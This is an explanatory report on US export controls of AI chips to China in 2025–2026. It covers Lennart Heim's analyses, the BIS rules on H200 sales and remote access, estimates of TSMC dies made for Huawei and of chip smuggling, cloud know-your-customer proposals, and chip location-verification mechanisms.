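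Heim thought the number of chips mattered more than the quality of each one. "If I could ask for one thing, please reduce the quantity," he said. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips a year, while projections of H20 sales to China ran to a million, five times as many. Heim said he would see a sale of a few thousand, or even 200,000, very differently.

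But counting chips hides a large difference between training and inference. If all 200,000 Ascends were 910Cs, their combined TPP would be about 2.4 billion. A million H20s, each with a seventh of the H100's TPP, would have about 2.3 billion. The sales would therefore have roughly doubled the processing power China got from a year of Huawei's output. The H20s would also have supplied more than six times as much memory bandwidth as the Ascends. Heim's fivefold figure is therefore reasonable for inference but far too high for training.

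### The case for selling

Supporters of sales argue that each chip Nvidia sells in China takes a sale from Huawei, leaving Huawei with less money to improve its products and fewer programmers working on its software. They also argue that sales keep Chinese developers on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which could give Washington leverage later. Lutnick spoke of getting China addicted to American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that giving up the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Some supporters add that China would be less likely to attack Taiwan if it depended on chips made there.

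Heim took the first argument seriously and agreed that Huawei's software would improve more slowly with fewer users. He also agreed that selling chips might do little harm if AI turned out not to be decisive within four or five years, because much better chips would have replaced them by then. But he did not think sales would change China's plans. The Chinese government regards a domestic chip industry as an existential priority, and phone chips pay for much of its progress in manufacturing. He noted that Chinese cloud companies were already buying Huawei's Ascend chips as insurance against another American ban.

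Heim compared leaving CUDA to a one-time moving cost and noted that Google had moved to its own chips. He accepted the Taiwan argument only "on the margin". If Washington wanted China to have more computing power, he preferred that American companies rent it out through the cloud, because they could cut off a customer later. Such rentals were legal in August 2025, but BIS has since introduced controls on remote access.

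Heim was more worried about high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China had reportedly asked for in trade talks, than about H20s. Selling finished chips gives China a fixed amount of computing power, whereas selling HBM would help Huawei make better chips of its own. He said that in Beijing's place he would ask for HBM first.

### The H200 rule

In December 2025, the month Heim left RAND, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 chip. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) article that argues for keeping the controls, calculated that the H200 had more than six times the H20's processing power and nine times the maximum allowed under the existing thresholds.

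BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2026. Under the rule, BIS would consider each application separately and cap exports of each chip at half the number sold in the United States. Exporters had to certify that no military-linked buyer would use the chips and that the exports would not delay deliveries to American customers. An American laboratory had to test each shipment first. The next day, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff, which the government could collect when the chips entered the United States for testing.

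CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and assumed that 85 percent went to American customers, which gives the size of the cap:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

Including a comparable AMD chip brought the total to about 890,000. Heim, who had left RAND by then, estimated up to a million, as did IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (March 2026). By the CFR article's ratio, 850,000 H200s have more processing power than five million H20s, so the new rule allowed China far more processing power than the H20 sales Heim had opposed the previous summer.

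How much this would add to China's own supply depends on Huawei. CNAS used two forecasts of its 2026 output, from SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg, and treated Huawei's planned 910D as roughly equal to an H100:

| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei chips | H200-equivalents | Export cap as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 300,000 910Cs | 228,000 | 3.9 |
| Bloomberg | 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 910Ds | 556,000 | 1.6 |
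| CNAS's average | – | 390,000 | 2.3 |

SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of HBM to limit production, which fits Heim's concern about selling HBM to China. If Bloomberg was right, Huawei was on course to make more than three times as many chips as Lutnick's figure for 2025, and the quantity argument was already somewhat weaker. Reaching the cap would still have more than doubled China's new supply for the year.

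CNAS doubted that the safeguards would work. A Chinese company could pass the chips to someone else or rent them to the military, and Chinese law would require it to cooperate with the security services. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* reached a similar conclusion. CNAS also thought exporters could not honestly promise to leave American supply unaffected, because the H200 needs the same scarce manufacturing capacity as Nvidia's newer chips. But CNAS acknowledged that the American lead would still grow if American compute kept tripling each year while exports stayed fixed.

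CNAS's analysis drew on Heim's earlier work to show which chips the rule covered. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, also used Heim's work in testimony to the House in April 2026. Opponents of the sales were still using Heim's research after he had left RAND, even as the administration moved toward allowing them.

### What China bought

Very few H200s reached China in the first half of 2026. By May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered none. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Washington was not obviously the cause of the delay, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia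 H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

The main obstacle was Beijing. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in China over whether to buy H200s to speed up AI development or refuse them to build up domestic suppliers. The government chose to ration them. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, although Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. Chinese officials wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for import approval, two people told Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

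This weakens the argument that sales would keep China dependent. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government was willing to slow them down to give Huawei a market, much as Heim had expected. China's compute shortage is also weaker evidence that the controls work, since part of the shortage in 2026 was Beijing's own choice.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before, amid allegations that included an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If those sales covered 600,000 H200s,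 the price would be only $4,000 per chip, far below normal, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales or the stockpile was smaller than Reuters's sources believed.

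## How do controlled chips reach China, and what did Heim propose?

Licensed sales are one source of China's AI computing power. A front company can also order chips from a foreign factory for a banned buyer, and smugglers can send finished chips through a third country. A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre abroad, which US rules generally allowed until November 2026. Public estimates for chips made for Huawei and for smuggled chips each range from several hundred thousand to more than a million H100-equivalents, but rented computing power is much harder to count.

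### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

In the essay that RAND republished in May 2025, Heim described a "massive failure" of the controls. US rules bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, but TSMC had made about 3 million dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) for Huawei through a Chinese proxy. The dies went into Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Heim blamed TSMC for "lacking basic due diligence". According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, TSMC and the analysis firm TechInsights discovered the scheme, and TSMC stopped the shipments. Notebookcheck reported that a teardown of the 910C had confirmed that it contained TSMC dies.

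Heim put their combined computing power at about one million H100s. He did not show the calculation, but the chips' specifications allow a check. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two. The 910C's TPP of 12,032 is about 76 percent of the H100's 15,832, so if all the dies went into 910Cs:

3,000,000 ÷ 2 × 0.76 = 1,140,000 H100-equivalents

This assumes that every die ends up in a working chip, but some dies are defective and others fail when the manufacturer assembles them into a package. Heim's rounded figure of one million allows for losses of about 12 percent.

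Others started from different counts. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies, while SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gave 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Those chips would use exactly 2.9 million dies, so SemiAnalysis allowed for no losses at all. The last column below shows the effect of an illustrative 25 percent loss:

| Source of the count | Dies | H100-equivalents, no losses | H100-equivalents, 25% lost |
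|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2.0 million | 760,000 | 570,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2.9 million | 1,100,000 | 830,000 |
| Heim | 3.0 million | 1,140,000 | 860,000 |

Heim's figure of one million is therefore plausible but on the high side. The H100-equivalent compares chips only by peak arithmetic speed, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, so it ignores Huawei's weaker networking and software.

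Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory to turn the dies into usable chips. Heim wrote that Chinese firms had stockpiled enough for the next few years because news of the December 2024 memory restrictions had leaked in July of that year. CSIS questioned whether Huawei had enough, and Notebookcheck expected memory to be the bottleneck. If memory did run short, many of the dies would have sat unused for some time.

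The stock of TSMC dies is also running down. Epoch AI expects Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, to depend much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. BIS responded to the TSMC case in January 2025 with a stricter rule that requires chip factories to presume an advanced chip is controlled unless certain conditions are met. In June 2026, David Feith, a former National Security Council official, warned in Senate testimony that Chinese firms might still have a legal way to order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung (Feith 2026, in *AI and the American Dream*). BIS's November 2026 rule left chip designers in countries subject to licensing with fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

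### Smuggling through third countries

Heim wrote that the TSMC case dwarfed "even the highest estimates" of smuggling, which he said typically involved tens of thousands of chips. In April 2025, he examined a surge in Taiwanese exports of likely AI chips to Malaysia, but said the trade data could not show where the chips went. Customs records group goods into broad categories and list the country a shipment enters, but not whether a Malaysian data centre installed the servers or someone sent them on to China.

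In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so importers there have less reason to hide them from customs than exporters in Malaysia do. Epoch AI called the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is good evidence that some trade went unreported, but it doesn't identify the chips, and countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

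Researchers have also tried to estimate smuggling directly. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the stock that sellers claimed implied around 100,000 H100s. The paper treated these figures as probably unreliable and combined them with press reports. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), its estimate appears alongside two later ones:

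| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

These estimates are less independent than they look. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

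Epoch AI estimated how many chips had been diverted to China in two ways, then blended the results into a final estimate. The first method added up alleged cases involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that investigators and journalists had detected around a quarter of all diversion. That would imply a total of 1.1 million, but Epoch AI discounted allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, which lowered its median to 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000.

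Two companies, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for 89 percent of the alleged total behind the export-side figure. Earlier cases were much smaller. In December 2025, US prosecutors made public a case against Hao Global, whose plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. In March 2026, they charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a large American server maker, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia. Feith said it would be the largest export-control case in US history. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, but notes that the indictment explicitly says only $510 million worth of servers reached China.

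Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's inspections found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, although some may never have gone to China.

In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*). Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. In November 2026, Yang also reported on purchases by institutions that US rules bar from receiving the chips (2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*).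 White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*).

Epoch AI's later estimate of smuggling weakens Heim's comparison. Its median is about two thirds of the computing power he attributed to the TSMC dies, and the top of its range is well above his figure. Smuggling on that scale would have increased the compute China got from legal imports and its own production by about half. But it would be only about 3 percent of the world's stock, so the estimate is weaker evidence against his broader claim that the United States has far more compute than China.

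### Renting chips abroad

Export controls traditionally apply when an item crosses a border, but a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia gets the computing power without importing anything. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes such rentals. ChinaTalk argued that the US government cannot know how China uses this computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

Heim had proposed such customer checks in March 2024, mainly to help governments oversee the most advanced AI models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compared cloud companies to banks, which must check who their customers are and help stop illegal payments. It proposed that cloud companies secure their data centres, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers tell regulators, and cut off those who break the rules.

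Biden's 2023 order had already begun to require identity checks on foreign customers and reports when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and his co-authors wanted to extend the checks to American customers who used enough compute to train a frontier model. Ordinary users would fall far below that level, which would limit the cost and intrusion.

The proposal depends on what a cloud company can learn without reading its customers' code or data. It already has billing records and basic figures on how hard the hardware is working. Heim and colleagues thought it could probably use these to tell a large training run from inference and calculate how much compute the customer had used. It could not confirm what data went into the model or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. Customers might disguise their work. Some AI developers own their data centres, so the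 rules would have to cover internal use too. Heim and colleagues also warned that developers could move to countries with weaker rules unless other governments joined in.

The US government was slow to restrict rentals to Chinese companies, and for a time it may have made access easier. According to Feith, the AI Diffusion Framework had incorporated older limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies outside China. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Framework in May 2025, those limits apparently lapsed, and Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

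The BIS rule of November 2026 addressed remote access. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS's text covers data centres "wherever located", although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the rule as covering those in embargoed countries. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

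BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion high. Companies with an American parent are exempt if they report to BIS, much as validated end users would have had to under the Framework.

The rule and Heim's proposal both require data centres to identify their large customers, but there is no evidence that BIS drew on his work. Heim and his co-authors wanted to find developers of powerful models in any country, including the United States, and saw cutting off their access as a possible response to violations. BIS, by contrast, starts with the customer's nationality and requires permission before the chips are shipped or the service begins.

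The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, and this exemption could be hard to police. A cloud company may be able to tell training from inference, but proving that a customer is running only a recommender could require the access to code and data that Heim and his co-authors hoped to avoid.

### Checks on the chips themselves

Heim also worked on hardware-enabled mechanisms, features built into or added to a chip that help check or limit where or how someone uses it. Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* describes a working paper on them by Gabriel Kulp, Heim and five colleagues, which RAND published in January 2024. According to its subtitle, the paper aimed to find technical solutions that could exempt some chips from export controls. It examined two mechanisms and how attackers might defeat them.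 Offline licensing lets a chip work only while it holds a valid digital licence. A fixed set lets chips communicate at full speed only within a small group, which makes them much less useful for training a large model. RAND later published a report from a workshop on such mechanisms.

The blogger struct (2024) compared the idea to digital rights management, the technology that film and music companies use to stop copying. The comparison is a reasonable warning, because both have to resist tampering by someone who has the device.

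Checking a chip's location is simpler. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers methods based on network delay the most promising. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the delay sets a maximum distance. For a reply that takes 10 milliseconds:

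300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within that time cannot be on Hainan, a Chinese island province almost 2,000 kilometres away. A slow response proves much less, since an ordinary network fault could cause it. The method also depends on keeping the key secret. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that exporters could introduce such checks with little delay, using functions that advanced chips already have, but that other mechanisms may need years of research.

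Location checks would help mainly against smuggling. Rented chips in Malaysia would pass the checks because they really are in Malaysia. The TSMC dies went into Huawei's own products, which no American check would cover.

Heim's most ambitious work on the subject concerned treaties. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, with Heim as a co-author, asked how rival states could check each other's large AI projects without exposing secret models or data. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared computing work was what its owner said, and that nobody was hiding other data centres. The paper proposed six sources of evidence:

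- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each could in principle verify compliance alone, and together they would make cheating harder. The authors also thought that reliable checks on use might let the United States replace some countrywide export bans, allowing American companies to sell more.

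Baker and colleagues were much less confident about timing. States could start whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly soon, but could not be sure how well these would work against a government determined to cheat. The researchers expected that states could probably get around the chip features and external devices until research advanced substantially. Some existing chips might have to be replaced. They also warned that verification could leak secrets and concentrate power, and suggested requiring several parties to approve any use of a tool that can shut chips down.

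Nvidia has objected to that kind of control. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that back doors and kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. This is a serious objection to offline licensing, which can stop a chip from working, but a weaker one to a location check that only reports an answer.

The Chip Security Act would require location checks for export-controlled AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls*. As drafted, it would accept inspections of data centres, statements from companies or location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements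 "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him otherwise: "yeah, of course we can do this." He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions about it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November 2026, the Senate was considering including the Act in its annual defence bill. In early December, Senator Jim Banks said the bill contained export-control legislation from Cotton and others and urged the Senate to pass it, according to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the bill.
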